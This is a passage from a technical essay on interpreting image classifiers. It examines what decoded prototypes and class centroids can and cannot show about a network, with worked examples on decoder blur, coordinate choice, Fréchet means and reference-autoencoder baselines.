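| Prototype | Match, image A | Match, image B | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

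Multiplying the matches by the weights and adding the results gives image A 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "royal". Image B gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "emperor". The best match in both images is the royal beak, with a value of 8. An explanation that lists only the best match is therefore "because of the royal beak" for both images, although the predictions differ.

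Soria and colleagues propose listing enough facts about an input's latent code to guarantee the prediction, so that every input for which these facts hold gets the same prediction. They call this set of facts an abductive latent explanation. One way to build it is to add prototypes in order of how well they match the input and check the worst case after each step.

For image A, suppose we know only that the royal beak has a match of 8 and that no other match is higher. Both emperor prototypes could then also have matches of 8, which would make the answer "emperor". Adding the emperor neck patch, which has a match of 3, limits the remaining matches to at most 3. In the worst case, emperor then gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and royal gets 15 + 80 = 95, so the prediction must be "royal". This guarantee depends on including a prototype that counts against the answer, because its low match limits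 how strong the opposing evidence can be.

These explanations are often long. The prototype-by-prototype method needed an average of 41 prototypes on CIFAR-10, 37 for correct predictions and 62 for wrong ones. It needed 239 on photographs of 200 bird species. The handwritten digits were the only data set where ten or fewer were enough on average, and Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for their models are misleading. A second method, which uses the distances between prototypes, often gives shorter explanations for small images, with about 9 items on CIFAR-10. For wrong predictions on the birds, however, it had to include all 98,000 possible pairs of a prototype and an image region. Soria and colleagues accept that explanations of this size are hardly readable, but they see the size as a finding about the networks.

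Under a strict nearest-centroid rule, the nearest centroid determines the class, so two inputs with the same nearest centroid can't get different predictions. A single distance can also guarantee the prediction. If a code's distance to the centroid of the threes is less than half the distance from that centroid to the nearest other one, then by the triangle inequality no other centroid is closer to the code, and the rule predicts "3". The prediction of Li and colleagues' digit network depends on all 15 distances and their weights, so one distance isn't enough to guarantee it.

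### Used by the model, drawn by the decoder

ProtoVAE, ProtoPNet and the digit network of Li and colleagues therefore use prototypes in their decisions by design, but those prototypes are learned rather than calculated as averages. Prototypical networks and KMEx use true averages. For an ordinary classifier with a separately trained decoder, showing that the decision uses the centroid requires evidence from that classifier, such as the elimination test on its codes.

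None of these models needs a decoder to make a prediction. In the digit network, the decoder influences what the encoder learns, but replacing it after training might change how the decoded prototypes look without changing any prediction. Li and colleagues argue that their decoder can be trusted to decode the prototypes because its average squared error on the training scans is 4.22. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this is about 0.07 per pixel, which is small. But they measured the error on the codes of real scans. R₁ keeps the learned prototypes near such codes, whereas a class average may lie in a gap between them, where the decoder was not trained.

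The case that an ordinary classifier uses centroids is strongest under neural collapse, but neural collapse also makes the rendering worse. Suppose the codes of all 5,500 threes in a training set have collapsed to a single point. A decoder trained on these codes receives the same 40 numbers for every three, and the image that minimises its squared error is the pixel-by-pixel average of the 5,500 scans. The classifier would use the centroid in this case, but anyone could produce the same image by averaging the labelled scans, without running the classifier.

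## Why a decoded centroid looks smooth, and what missing detail shows

If every image of a 3 has the same code, a decoder trained on squared error can do no better than output their average. Most codes retain more detail, but the decoder still averages over whatever they leave out. This is one reason decoded centroids look smooth. People then draw conclusions from the missing detail. For example, if all the decoded pictures are the same colour, they may infer that the model ignores colour. They may be right, but quite different codes could produce the same picture.

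### The best guess under squared error

Consider a single pixel, and suppose that many images share the code z. The pixel is 1 in half of these images and 0 in the rest, and the decoder has to output one value v for all of them. Its expected squared error is

½(1 − v)² + ½v² = (v − ½)² + ¼

This is smallest at v = ½, where it equals 0.25. An output of 0 or 1 would be exactly right half the time, but its expected error is 0.5. The decoder therefore learns to draw a grey pixel, although the pixel isn't grey in any of the images. For any other mix of values,

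E[(x − v)² | z] = Var(x | z) + (E[x | z] − v)²

The decoder has no influence on the variance, and the other term is zero when v is the mean. Squared error adds up over pixels, so the best possible decoder returns the conditional mean of the whole image:

g*(z) = E[x | z]

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, used this result to study what image classifiers retain. They trained decoders on the layers of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They called the output the "expected pre-image", meaning the weighted average of all natural images that could have produced a given code. They took blur as a measure of how much information about the image a layer discards. The pictures decoded from AlexNet's higher layers were blurrier than those from its lower ones.

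Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, writes the conditional mean for data that consist of a few typical images a_j:

g*(z) = Σ_j r_j(z) a_j, with r_j(z) = π_j q_j(z) / Σ_i π_i q_i(z)

Here π_j is how common image j is, and q_j(z) is the density of the codes that the VAE's encoder gives image j. The weight r_j(z) is the probability that code z came from image j. Where two images are equally probable, a pixel that is 1 in one and 0 in the other comes out as 0.5. The derivation assumes that the decoder can produce any output for any code, and Kalinin notes that a real trained decoder may not reach this optimum.

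The formula also shows that a decoded centroid can lose detail without looking blurred. In one of Kalinin's illustrations, the codes of two equally common images follow bell curves around −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the first image is a plain seven and the second a seven with a crossbar, the centroid is at 0, where the decoder draws the bar at half strength. If 55% of the sevens are crossed and the curves stay where they are, the centroid moves only to 0.15, but the probability of a crossed seven there is 92%, so the bar is almost fully dark. If a tenth of the sevens are crossed, the centroid is at −1.2 and the bar vanishes. With an optimal decoder, the decoded centroid can therefore show a feature that only a slim majority of the class has, or omit a minority's feature and still look sharp, with no sign of the omission.

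### Two places where detail disappears

Detail can disappear when the researcher averages the codes, and it can disappear when the decoder fills in what a code leaves open. For any pixel, the variation across a class splits into two corresponding parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

Var(E[x | z]) is the variation that the codes retain. An optimal decoder reproduces it when decoding the images one by one, but averaging the codes can remove it. E[Var(x | z)] is the remaining variation, which a squared-error decoder averages out even when decoding a single image. A blurry patch in a decoded centroid could come from losing either kind of variation.

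*AutoProtoNet* (2022) adds a decoder to a prototypical network and decodes the class averages that the network uses. On CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, the decoded pictures were generally too blurry to help a person judge whether the model had learned enough about a class. The researchers partly blamed the photographs' low resolution. Averaging the codes and information missing from each code could also have contributed, but the pictures don't show how much.

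The effect of averaging codes also depends on the layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox mixed the codes of two photographs in varying proportions and decoded the results. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, this gave an overlay of the two, much like a pixel average. One layer further up, one photograph smoothly morphed into the other. A class average from the lower layer would probably look like many faint images overlaid, while one from the higher layer could look like a single plausible object, even though no such object exists.

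Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *VFMF*, measured how this kind of averaging affects predictions in another setting. Their model can sample many possible continuations of a video in the latent space of a large image model. In one evaluation they averaged the sampled codes and decoded the mean once, as one does to make a decoded centroid. In another they decoded each sample separately and kept the best score. On simulated scenes with 64 real futures each, the best sample did much better than the mean, especially when the model had seen few frames. Choosing the best sample requires knowing the real futures, so the comparison favours single samples. On street scenes, where only one real future was available, the best sample sometimes did worse than the mean.

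### Cars in one colour

Li and colleagues drew a conclusion from missing detail when they trained their prototype network to classify the viewing angle in pictures of cars. The data set has 183 computer models of cars, each rendered in colour from 11 angles, and the network had as many prototypes as angles. It was right on 93.5% of the 154 test images, compared with 94.2% for an ordinary network, a difference of one image. All the decoded prototypes had the same "average" colour. They concluded that the network "has determined that the color of a car is not important" for classifying the angle.

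It would make sense for the network to learn this, because each car appears once at every angle, so a car's colour doesn't help predict its angle. But one could expect this from how the data set was built, before seeing any prototype. Whether the pictures add evidence depends on how the network could have produced them.

Suppose half the cars are pure red and half are pure blue. On the car's body, the red channel is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.25. If a network's code drops colour, each car shares its code with a car of the other colour, so the decoder draws every car at 0.5 red and 0.5 blue, which is purple. A second network, whose code keeps colour, draws red cars red and blue cars blue. But if the vector that represents the class lies midway between the red and blue codes, it decodes to the same purple. The two pictures of the class are then identical, although the first network's code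 loses all the colour variance and the second's keeps all of it.

However, the R₁ term in Li and colleagues' loss pulls each prototype towards the nearest real code. For a prototype that serves a whole class, their R₂ term is smallest when the prototype is the class average. Put the blue cars at −1 on the colour number, the red cars at 1 and the prototype at p. With equal weights, and leaving out a common factor, the two terms come to

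(1 − |p|)² + (p² + 1)

This is smallest at p = ½ or p = −½, halfway between the average and a real car. If nothing else in the loss acted on colour, some prototypes would probably be reddish and others bluish. Eleven prototypes in one neutral colour would then be fairly good evidence that the code had dropped colour.

The evidence is weaker if the cars have many colours. Some car may then lie close to the average, so R₁ is almost zero there and R₂ keeps the prototype in the middle. Li and colleagues also compute R₁ on a random batch of images at each training step, so the nearest code changes from step to step. Their loss also includes the reconstruction error, which pushes the encoder to keep colour, because a wrong colour adds error across the many pixels of a car's body. The pull towards real codes makes it somewhat more likely that the code dropped colour, but the eleven pictures are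 also compatible with a code that kept it.

### Decoding the codes one at a time

One can tell the two cases apart by recolouring the same picture of a car red and then blue, encoding both versions, and decoding each code separately. If the decoded pictures are red and blue, the code keeps colour, and the prototypes' uniform colour comes from where they lie. If both are purple, colour is missing from the individual codes too, or at least the decoder can't recover it. The result can also lie in between. If the red channel decodes to 0.7 for the red version and 0.3 for the blue one, instead of 1 and 0, the variance is 0.04, so the codes retain 16% of the original variance of 0.25. In the body of their paper, Li and colleagues print individual reconstructions only for the handwritten digits, which have no colour.

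The test should change only the colour of the same car and check whether the decoded colour changes too, because a decoder can add colours that aren't in the code, as with the yellow school bus. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to produce colour photographs from hand-designed descriptions of greyscale images. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because they had learned what colour such things usually are. They left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

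Dosovitskiy and Brox ran this experiment on AlexNet with a photograph of a red apple. They shifted its hue to make a green and a blue version, and decoded each version from the network's last layer, which has one number per class. The decoder recovered the colours precisely. Most of the information was in the low scores of classes that the network had not chosen, and removing the five highest scores did little harm to the picture. They also decoded artificial codes in which one class's number was active and all the others were zero. The results looked more like an average of all images of the class than a stereotypical apple or school bus. Someone who saw only these class pictures could not tell how precisely the layer records the colour of an individual apple.

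If the colour doesn't survive, the result is harder to interpret, because the decoder may have lost it. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet by searching for an image whose code matches a given one. Their pictures from the higher layers were sharper than those of Dosovitskiy and Brox, but the colours and positions of objects were completely lost. From these pictures alone, one would have concluded that the higher layers discard colour. One can check without the decoder by training a simple classifier to predict a car's colour from its code. If it succeeds on new cars, the code contains the colour.

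### Stripes and collars

Li and colleagues drew a similar conclusion after training the network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. The network reached 89.95% accuracy, and its 15 decoded prototypes had fewer stripes, collars and textures than the real pictures. They took this as a sign that a garment's outline was more useful to the network than its fine details.

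The two explanations for the cars apply here as well. The codes may have dropped the collars, or they may have kept them while the prototypes settled among garments with and without one. As the crossed sevens show, a detail that only a minority has can vanish entirely. But a code might also lack a collar simply because collars are small, which has nothing to do with classification. If 12 pixels of a collar are each off by 0.5, the squared error is 12 × 0.5² = 3. If the brightness of a whole shirt is off by 0.1 over 400 pixels, the error is 400 × 0.1² = 4. An encoder limited to 40 numbers may therefore describe the shirt's brightness first and leave out the collar. The network would then have lost the collar without having learned that collars don't matter.

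Stripes are harder to test, because decoding individual codes may not reveal them. Suppose the code of a shirt records that it has fine black and white stripes, but not where each stripe begins. Every pixel could then be black or white, so a squared-error decoder draws plain grey. Its expected error is 0.25 per pixel, compared with 0.5 if it drew stripes and guessed their position. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, similarly note that a flat grey picture is only half as far from a zebra pattern as the same pattern shifted by one stripe is. The decoded shirt would therefore have no stripes, even though the network could distinguish striped shirts from plain ones without error. Car colour is easier to test because it fills a large area, so uncertainty about the exact position of an edge barely affects it.

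Schneider and Vlachos compared these clothing prototypes with their own pictures, which they decoded from an ordinary classifier's codes for single images, and found that neither showed stripes or texture. They concluded that both methods focus on information relevant for classification. Averaging over a class can't explain the missing stripes in their pictures, since each came from a single code. This somewhat supports the view that clothing classifiers lose such detail. But a decoder that minimises pixel error would remove fine stripes of uncertain position in both cases, so the decoders may partly explain the agreement. Training a classifier to predict "striped" or "plain" from the codes would be a better test for stripes than decoding another picture.

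### Kept in the code, ignored by the decision

Finding colour in the codes would still not show that the decision uses it. This is easy to see in the simplest version of Li and colleagues' network, where the score of class k is −‖z − p_k‖². Let z_c be the colour part of a car's code, and suppose all eleven prototypes have the same colour value p_c. Each of the eleven scores then contains the same term,

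−(z_c − p_c)²

and since the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, the term cancels. The code could record the exact paint of every car, and the predicted angle would never depend on it.

In this version, the prototypes' shared colour supports Li and colleagues' conclusion about the decision, provided that it reflects a shared value in the codes, whether or not the encoder keeps colour. But their actual networks learn the weights on the distances. The colour term for class k is then (z_c − p_c)² times the sum of the weights for that class, and it cancels only if the sums are equal. In the network for handwritten digits, the sums differ, at about −8.3 for the digit 0 and −3.7 for the digit 2. With such weights, a car's paint could still shift the odds between two angles.

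One can test whether the decision uses colour by recolouring a test image and checking whether the predicted angle changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox also looked at AlexNet's predictions when they changed the hue of their apple image, and concluded that colour can be very important for classification.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, study networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes. They measure how much each match depends on hue, saturation, contrast, texture and shape. In one of their examples, the network treats two image patches as alike because they have a similar texture, although a person would expect them to be dissimilar. A picture of a prototype can't show which of its properties the network uses, so they argue that prototypes themselves need explaining.

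### Sharper pictures from the same codes

Researchers can remove the blur from decoded pictures by changing the decoder's loss. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox combined three terms: the squared error on pixels, the squared error between the features that a separate network computes from the original and from the reconstruction, and an adversarial loss. The adversarial loss penalises the decoder when another network can tell its pictures from real photographs. With the combined loss, the pictures decoded from AlexNet's higher layers became much sharper and looked like natural images.

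When trained with only the pixel error and the adversarial loss, the decoder produced sharp pictures, but they showed objects that were not in the original photographs. This happened because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both terms. The decoder replaces an average with one specific picture, and the code doesn't determine which one.

Take the pixel that is 1 in half the compatible images. A decoder that always draws a crisp 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5, twice that of the grey value. This factor of two is general. If x′ is a random draw from the images compatible with z, then

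E[(x − x′)² | z] = 2 Var(x | z)

for each pixel, while the conditional mean gives Var(x | z). Dosovitskiy and Brox also found a higher pixel error for their sharper pictures. On a scale where 100% is the average distance between two different test photographs, reconstructions from AlexNet's first fully connected layer had a pixel error of 46% with the pixel loss alone and 55% with all three terms. Measured in AlexNet's own features, the error fell from 79% to 48%. The training rewarded similarity in AlexNet's features, so this fall is partly built in. But with features from a network trained on videos instead, the feature error was still only 57%.

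A sharper decoder can therefore show real information in the code that a squared-error decoder blurs away. If the code of a shirt records "striped" without the positions of the stripes, a decoder trained with a feature loss may draw stripes where a squared-error decoder draws grey. The presence of stripes would then come from the code, and their exact positions from the decoder, but a viewer could not tell this from the picture.

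With the encoder frozen, changing the loss can't add information about the input to the code, and a decoder that receives only the code can't restore what is missing from it. When the encoder and decoder train together, the loss can also change what the code contains. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained whole autoencoders, a simple classifier working from the codes was right about 35% of the time after training with squared error and 50% to 52% of the time with their combined loss. The sharper pictures from the combined loss therefore came from a different representation.

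One alternative is to generate many pictures from the same code. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) fits a probability distribution over the inputs compatible with a code. Sampling from that distribution produces many pictures, and diffusion decoders can do this too. If the model of the distribution is accurate, the code determines the features that stay the same across samples and leaves open those that vary. If a car's code has lost its colour, the samples would show red, blue and silver cars, whereas a squared-error decoder would show a single car in a colour that perhaps no car has.

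## Whether the centre of a class is well defined

Even a perfect decoder can only draw the code it receives, so its output depends on how the class is averaged. The arithmetic mean is one of several possible averages, and its position depends on the scale on which the network stores each feature. The mean can also lie far from the code of any real input, in a region where the decoder had little training.

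### The same model in other coordinates

Let φ be any invertible map that turns codes into other codes. Replace the encoder f with φ∘f, which applies f and then φ, and the decoder g with g∘φ⁻¹, which undoes φ before decoding. Every reconstruction stays exactly as it was:

g(φ⁻¹(φ(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

But the decoded centroid is now

g(φ⁻¹((1/n) Σ φ(f(x_i))))

which can be a different picture from g applied to the mean of the original codes.

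Suppose each code is a single number z, the decoder draws a bar of length z, and a class has two members with codes 1 and 9. The centroid, 5, decodes to a bar of length 5. A second network stores u = ln z instead, and its decoder draws a bar of length e^u. The codes are now 0 and 2.197, and their mean, 1.099, decodes to a bar of length 3. Both networks reproduce both bars perfectly, so the reconstruction error can't be used to choose between 5 and 3. Other increasing maps would give any length between 1 and 9. If the codes have two or more numbers, some smooth invertible map would even rearrange the codes of 5,500 threes so that their mean decodes to an 8. Training is unlikely to produce such a contorted map, but the reconstruction error doesn't rule it out.

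The same choice arises inside a single network. Many networks produce a number between 0 and 1 by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−u), to an unrestricted number u. If two codes have 0.5 and 0.99 in the same position, averaging after the sigmoid gives 0.745. Before the sigmoid, the numbers are 0 and 4.6, and their average is 2.3, which the sigmoid maps to 0.91. If this number controls the darkness of a pen stroke, the two centroids decode to visibly different strokes.

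Affine maps, which have the form φ(z) = Az + b with an invertible matrix A, do no harm, because

(1/n) Σ (A z_i + b) = A c + b = φ(c)

and φ⁻¹ turns this back into c. Doubling the codes of the two bars gives 2 and 18, with a mean of 10, which again decodes to length 5. Rotating, stretching or shifting the latent space therefore never changes a decoded centroid. It is enough for training to fix the coordinates up to an affine map.

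### How far a VAE's prior narrows the choice

Latent variables are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely. Those of deep networks usually aren't, because flexible networks can "compensate for any reparametrization of the latent space", as *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (2019) puts it. A VAE adds a constraint through its KL term, which pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, known as the prior.

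If each code were a single number and the codes followed a standard normal prior exactly, the centre of a class would be well defined. The only continuous invertible maps that preserve this prior are z and −z, and both are affine. In two dimensions, *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) gives a map that preserves the prior but isn't affine. It rotates each code about the origin by an angle that depends on the code's distance from the origin, θ = sin(π‖z‖) in radians. The normal distribution is equally dense in every direction, so rotating each ring of codes by its own angle leaves the distribution unchanged.

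Hauberg's map changes the decoded centroid. Suppose a class has two codes, (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), whose mean is (1, 0). The map rotates the first by 1 radian and the second by −1 radian, to (0.27, 0.42) and (0.81, −1.26). Their mean is (0.54, −0.42), and undoing the map takes it to about (0.05, −0.68). The new network therefore decodes the class mean to the output the old network would give at that point, which is almost a quarter turn away from both of the original codes. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) makes the general point that many models can share the same prior and the same distribution of data but have entirely different latent variables.

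A real VAE has less freedom than this, because its encoder adds independent noise to each number, and a swirl would bend the resulting clouds. Hauberg allows that such unspecified aspects of a model may explain why latent arithmetic sometimes works. But the most easily derived part of this constraint doesn't make the centroid better defined. Kalinin shows that, in an ideally trained VAE whose encoder and decoder can absorb any affine map, the KL term gives the codes an overall mean of zero and unit variance in every direction. This fixes the shift and scale, which never affected the decoded centroid, but it doesn't make the distribution normal. In Kalinin's model with two equally common images, whose codes are centred on m and −m with standard deviation s, the condition is m² + s² = 1. Two narrow clusters at 0.9 and −0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.44, satisfy it.

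Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained a model on gene-activity data twice from scratch. The clusters came out similar, but the distances between them changed considerably. With a linear decoder, as in probabilistic principal component analysis, retraining could only rotate the latent space, which would leave the decoded centroid unchanged.

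*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) discusses networks that learn by aligning the codes of related observations, such as two noisy versions of the same scene. If the true latent variables are Gaussian, one such method recovers them up to a linear map, which is enough to make the centroid well defined. The guarantee covers no other distribution in ordinary flat space, and many real variables, such as rotations and directions, aren't flat. For example, the codes of a cup photographed from every side may form a ring, and their mean would then be at the centre, away from the code of any photograph.

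### A mean far from every code

In high-dimensional spaces, a mean can be far from every code even when the codes don't form a ring. If the 128 numbers of a code are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the mean is the origin and the expected squared distance from it is 128, so a typical code is about √128 ≈ 11.3 from the mean. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7. The density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has so little volume that practically no codes fall there.

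Averaging N independent codes divides the variance of each number by N, so the mean has norm

√(128/N)

approximately. For N = 1,000, this is 0.36. Even the mean of two codes has norm 8, which is more than four standard deviations below the typical value. A decoder trained on such codes would have had almost no examples near the centroid, so its output there depends on how it happens to fill the gap. The problem is much milder in a small latent space. With three numbers per code, as in the jawbone model of Tsutsumi and colleagues, about 3% of standard normal codes lie within 0.5 of the origin.

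Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, measured the damage from averaging in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They ran the model backwards to obtain the codes of photographs from 50 classes, averaged groups of 3 to 25 codes from the same class, and generated an image from each of the 1,250 resulting centroids. A separate classifier recognised the right class in 0.286% of the images. Rescaling the centroids to a typical norm raised this to 44.6%, and their own correction, which multiplies the mean of K codes by √K, raised it to 46.3%. These codes are the model's starting noise, so they are close to the worst case for averaging.

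A typical norm isn't enough either. Bodin and colleagues gave the model a code with the most likely norm but the same value in every position, and image generation failed. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, found that rescaled centroids of tree frogs worked for small groups but failed for large ones. They describe each code as z_i = d + e_i, where d is a small part common to all the codes and e_i is independent noise. Averaging N codes shrinks the noise but not d. Rescaling then multiplies both by about √N, which is nearly 10 for 96 frogs, so d becomes large enough to spoil the image.

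In a latent space with strong class structure, d is large and the centroid stays far from the origin. Suppose the common part has norm 8 and accounts for half of the expected squared norm of 128. The mean of 1,000 codes then has a norm of about 8 instead of 0.36, but it is still about 8 away from a typical member because individual variation makes up the other half of the squared norm. Rescaling the mean to a norm of 11.3 would exaggerate what the class has in common by 41%, which makes it a poor correction for a picture meant to show those common features. The gap closes only as the individual variation becomes small, or if the decoder ignores the numbers in which the members differ.

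### Real examples and smaller groups

The simplest remedy is to show the real input whose code lies nearest to the centroid, much as Wei and colleagues show the nearest real sentence for each prototype. But a single example has its own quirks, so a viewer can't tell which features are typical of the class and which are specific to that scan.

The example nearest the centroid may also be hardly more central than any other. In the class just described, if the individual variation is normal and equal in all 128 directions, the closest of 1,000 members would be about 6.5 from the centroid, compared with 8 for a typical one. An affine change of coordinates can also change which example is nearest, even though it leaves the decoded centroid unchanged. If one scan differs from the centroid by (1, 0) and another by (0, 2), the first is nearer. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 makes the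 distances 3 and 2, so the second is then nearer.

Several centroids per class help if the class has separate groups, like the plain and crossed sevens, but they achieve little in a structureless cloud. Ten groups of 100 random codes would have means of norm 1.1, still far below 11.3. (Grouping by k-means would raise this somewhat, since it puts similar codes together.)

The groups themselves depend on how one measures distance. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) trained VAEs on sets of three digits and ran k-means on the codes, once with straight-line distance and once with distance along curved paths. They compared the groups with the true digits using the F-measure, where 100% is a perfect match. With curved paths, the score rose from 77.57% to 94.28% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 64.93% to 81.13% for 5, 6 and 9.

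### Means along curved paths

Arvanitidis and colleagues measure a path by how much the decoded picture changes along it. A small step Δ in latent space changes the picture by about JΔ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each pixel changes with each number of the code. The squared length of the step is then

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ

and the distance d(z, z′) between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, which mathematicians call a geodesic. The Fréchet mean generalises the ordinary mean to such distances. It is the code c that minimises Σ d(c, z_i)².

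For the two bars, this removes the difference between the networks. If each unit of length fills in one more pixel, the path from a bar of length 1 to a bar of length 9 has length 8 whether the network stores z or ln z, and the halfway point is a bar of length 5. Syrota and colleagues prove more generally that models describing the same data distribution give the same path lengths, provided that their decoders are smooth, never map two codes to the same picture and can produce the same set of pictures. Straight-line distances would be identifiable only if the surface of decoded pictures had no curvature.

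They also trained 30 models from different random starts and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Relative to their average, curved-path distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did, for both handwritten digits and celebrity faces. The VAE for faces didn't guarantee that different codes gave different pictures, so the benefit may extend beyond the cases the proof covers. The test doesn't show how much the decoded centroids themselves change between runs.

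The result depends on how one compares pictures. Someone who cared about the ratio of two bar lengths rather than their difference would get 3 again, in both networks. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but prefer an explicit choice about the data to one that results accidentally from training. The mean also may not be unique. If codes are spread evenly around a ring, every point on the ring minimises the sum. The mean is known to be unique when the data lie close enough together relative to the curvature, and in principle one can check this condition.

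The distances are also hard to compute, because each one requires an optimisation. *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* reports a case where a standard solver returned a longer path than the paper's method did. *Simultaneous Optimization of Geodesics and Fréchet Means* (2025) reduces the computation by finding the paths and the mean together, and applies this to groups of ten handwritten digits. The method also needs good estimates of the decoder's uncertainty. In an empty region the decoded picture may barely change, so a path through it appears very short. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore add a term that lengthens paths where the decoder is uncertain. They had to build a special network to estimate that uncertainty, because ordinary VAEs estimate it badly away from the data. Syrota and colleagues used eight decoders per model for the same purpose.

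Curved paths may also make little visible difference. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, computed both kinds of mean for four groups of 100 celebrity faces, such as people with blond hair and closed mouths, in a VAE with 32 numbers per code. The decoded pictures differed only subtly, in colour. This is evidence that a trained VAE can learn coordinates in which the ordinary mean works well, although Hauberg's argument shows that nothing in the prior guarantees it. Shao and colleagues tested one type of network on two data sets and caution against generalising. Curved paths also can't make a mixed class coherent. *Latent Space Non-Linear Statistics* (2018) computes a Fréchet mean for 256 handwritten even digits, but no single picture can represent a 0, a 2, a 4, a 6 and an 8.

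A more basic objection to explaining a classifier with the Fréchet mean is that the decoder determines the lengths of the curved paths used to compute it. Fitting two different decoders to the same frozen classifier leaves the ordinary centroid at the same point in latent space but can move the Fréchet mean. Using the Fréchet mean removes one arbitrary choice, but it lets decoder bias affect where the centre is, as well as how it looks when decoded.

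### Coordinates the classifier uses

The strongest reply to the coordinate argument is that a classifier's predictions can depend on the coordinates. Suppose one class has bars of lengths 1 and 9, another has only bars of length 2, and a network assigns each new bar to the class with the nearest centroid. If the network stores lengths, the centroids are 5 and 2, so it puts a bar of length 3 in the second class. If it stores logarithms, the centroids are ln 3 and ln 2, so it puts the same bar in the first class. The two networks are therefore different classifiers, and the arithmetic mean is part of any model that classifies by straight-line distance to class averages. The maps that preserve all straight-line distances are rotations, reflections and shifts, which are affine and leave the decoded centroid unchanged.

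Part of this reply extends to ordinary classifiers. Their last layer computes a score w·z + b for each class, and

(1/n) Σ (w·z_i + b) = w·c + b

so the centroid's scores are the average scores of the class. An affine change of coordinates can disappear into the weights of this layer, but a logarithm can't. For the sigmoid example, this favours averaging after the sigmoid if the last layer receives those values. The equation gives the mean a definite relation to the scores, though many other codes may have the same scores.

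The reply fails when the codes come from a separate autoencoder, because the classifier never uses that autoencoder's coordinates. It also doesn't address the gap in the decoder's training. A nearest-centroid classifier can calculate distances to a centroid of norm 8, but a decoder trained only on codes of norm 11.3 has to extrapolate to produce an image from it.

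## Comparing against a reference autoencoder, an untrained model and a known rule

A decoded picture may lack a detail or show a wrong one because of the classifier's code or because of the decoder, and comparing the picture with the original input doesn't show which. Schneider and Vlachos therefore train a second network of the same design, without the classifier, and use its pictures as a baseline. They decode single images, but the same baseline can serve for class averages. They also test an untrained classifier, which shows how good a decoded picture can be when the encoder has learned nothing.

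### Two networks with the same architecture

Schneider and Vlachos call their method of fitting a decoder to a frozen classifier ClaDec, short for "classifier-decoder". With the classifier's layers as the encoder f, the decoder g learns by minimising

‖x − g(f(x))‖²

over the training images. The reference autoencoder has an encoder f′ and a decoder g′ of the same architecture. These two learn together, without class labels, to minimise

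‖x − g′(f′(x))‖²

An explanation consists of the original image, ClaDec's picture and the reference's picture, side by side. Schneider and Vlachos attribute a distortion to the classifier only if it appears in ClaDec's picture and not in the reference's. For example, both networks lose the fine texture of handbags, so the classifier isn't necessarily responsible for that loss. The reference keeps the bags' grey tones and ClaDec doesn't, so Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on grey tones.

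Schneider and Vlachos motivate the comparison with a linear example. Suppose each input consists of two uncorrelated numbers, x₁ with variance 9 and x₂ with variance 1, both with mean zero, and the code can hold only one number. The best code for reconstruction is the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, which here is x₁. The reference therefore keeps x₁ and reconstructs x₂ as 0, with an average squared error of 1. A regression model that needs only x₂ has x₂ as its code. From that code, ClaDec's decoder recovers x₂ exactly and reconstructs x₁ as 0, with an average squared error of 9. They expect deep classifiers to behave similarly, with ClaDec's images less accurate than the reference's overall but relatively accurate in whatever matters for the task.

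### Results by layer

To test this, they trained a new classifier on the decoded pictures and measured its accuracy on held-out ones. If accuracy is higher on ClaDec's pictures than on the reference's, they take this as a sign that ClaDec captures the model's behaviour. The table gives their results for VGG, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes.

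| Decoded layer | Loss, ClaDec | Loss, reference | Accuracy on ClaDec pictures | Accuracy on reference pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth from last | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |
| Fourth from last | 0.10 | 0.02 | 48% | 41% |
| Third from last | 0.13 | 0.05 | 43% | 37% |
| Second from last | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |
| Last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |

ClaDec's images are further from the originals than the reference autoencoder's at every layer. A new classifier still learns more from ClaDec's images at every layer except the last, which fits the linear example. The trained layers apparently make class differences easier to learn, even after a decoder has turned their codes back into images.

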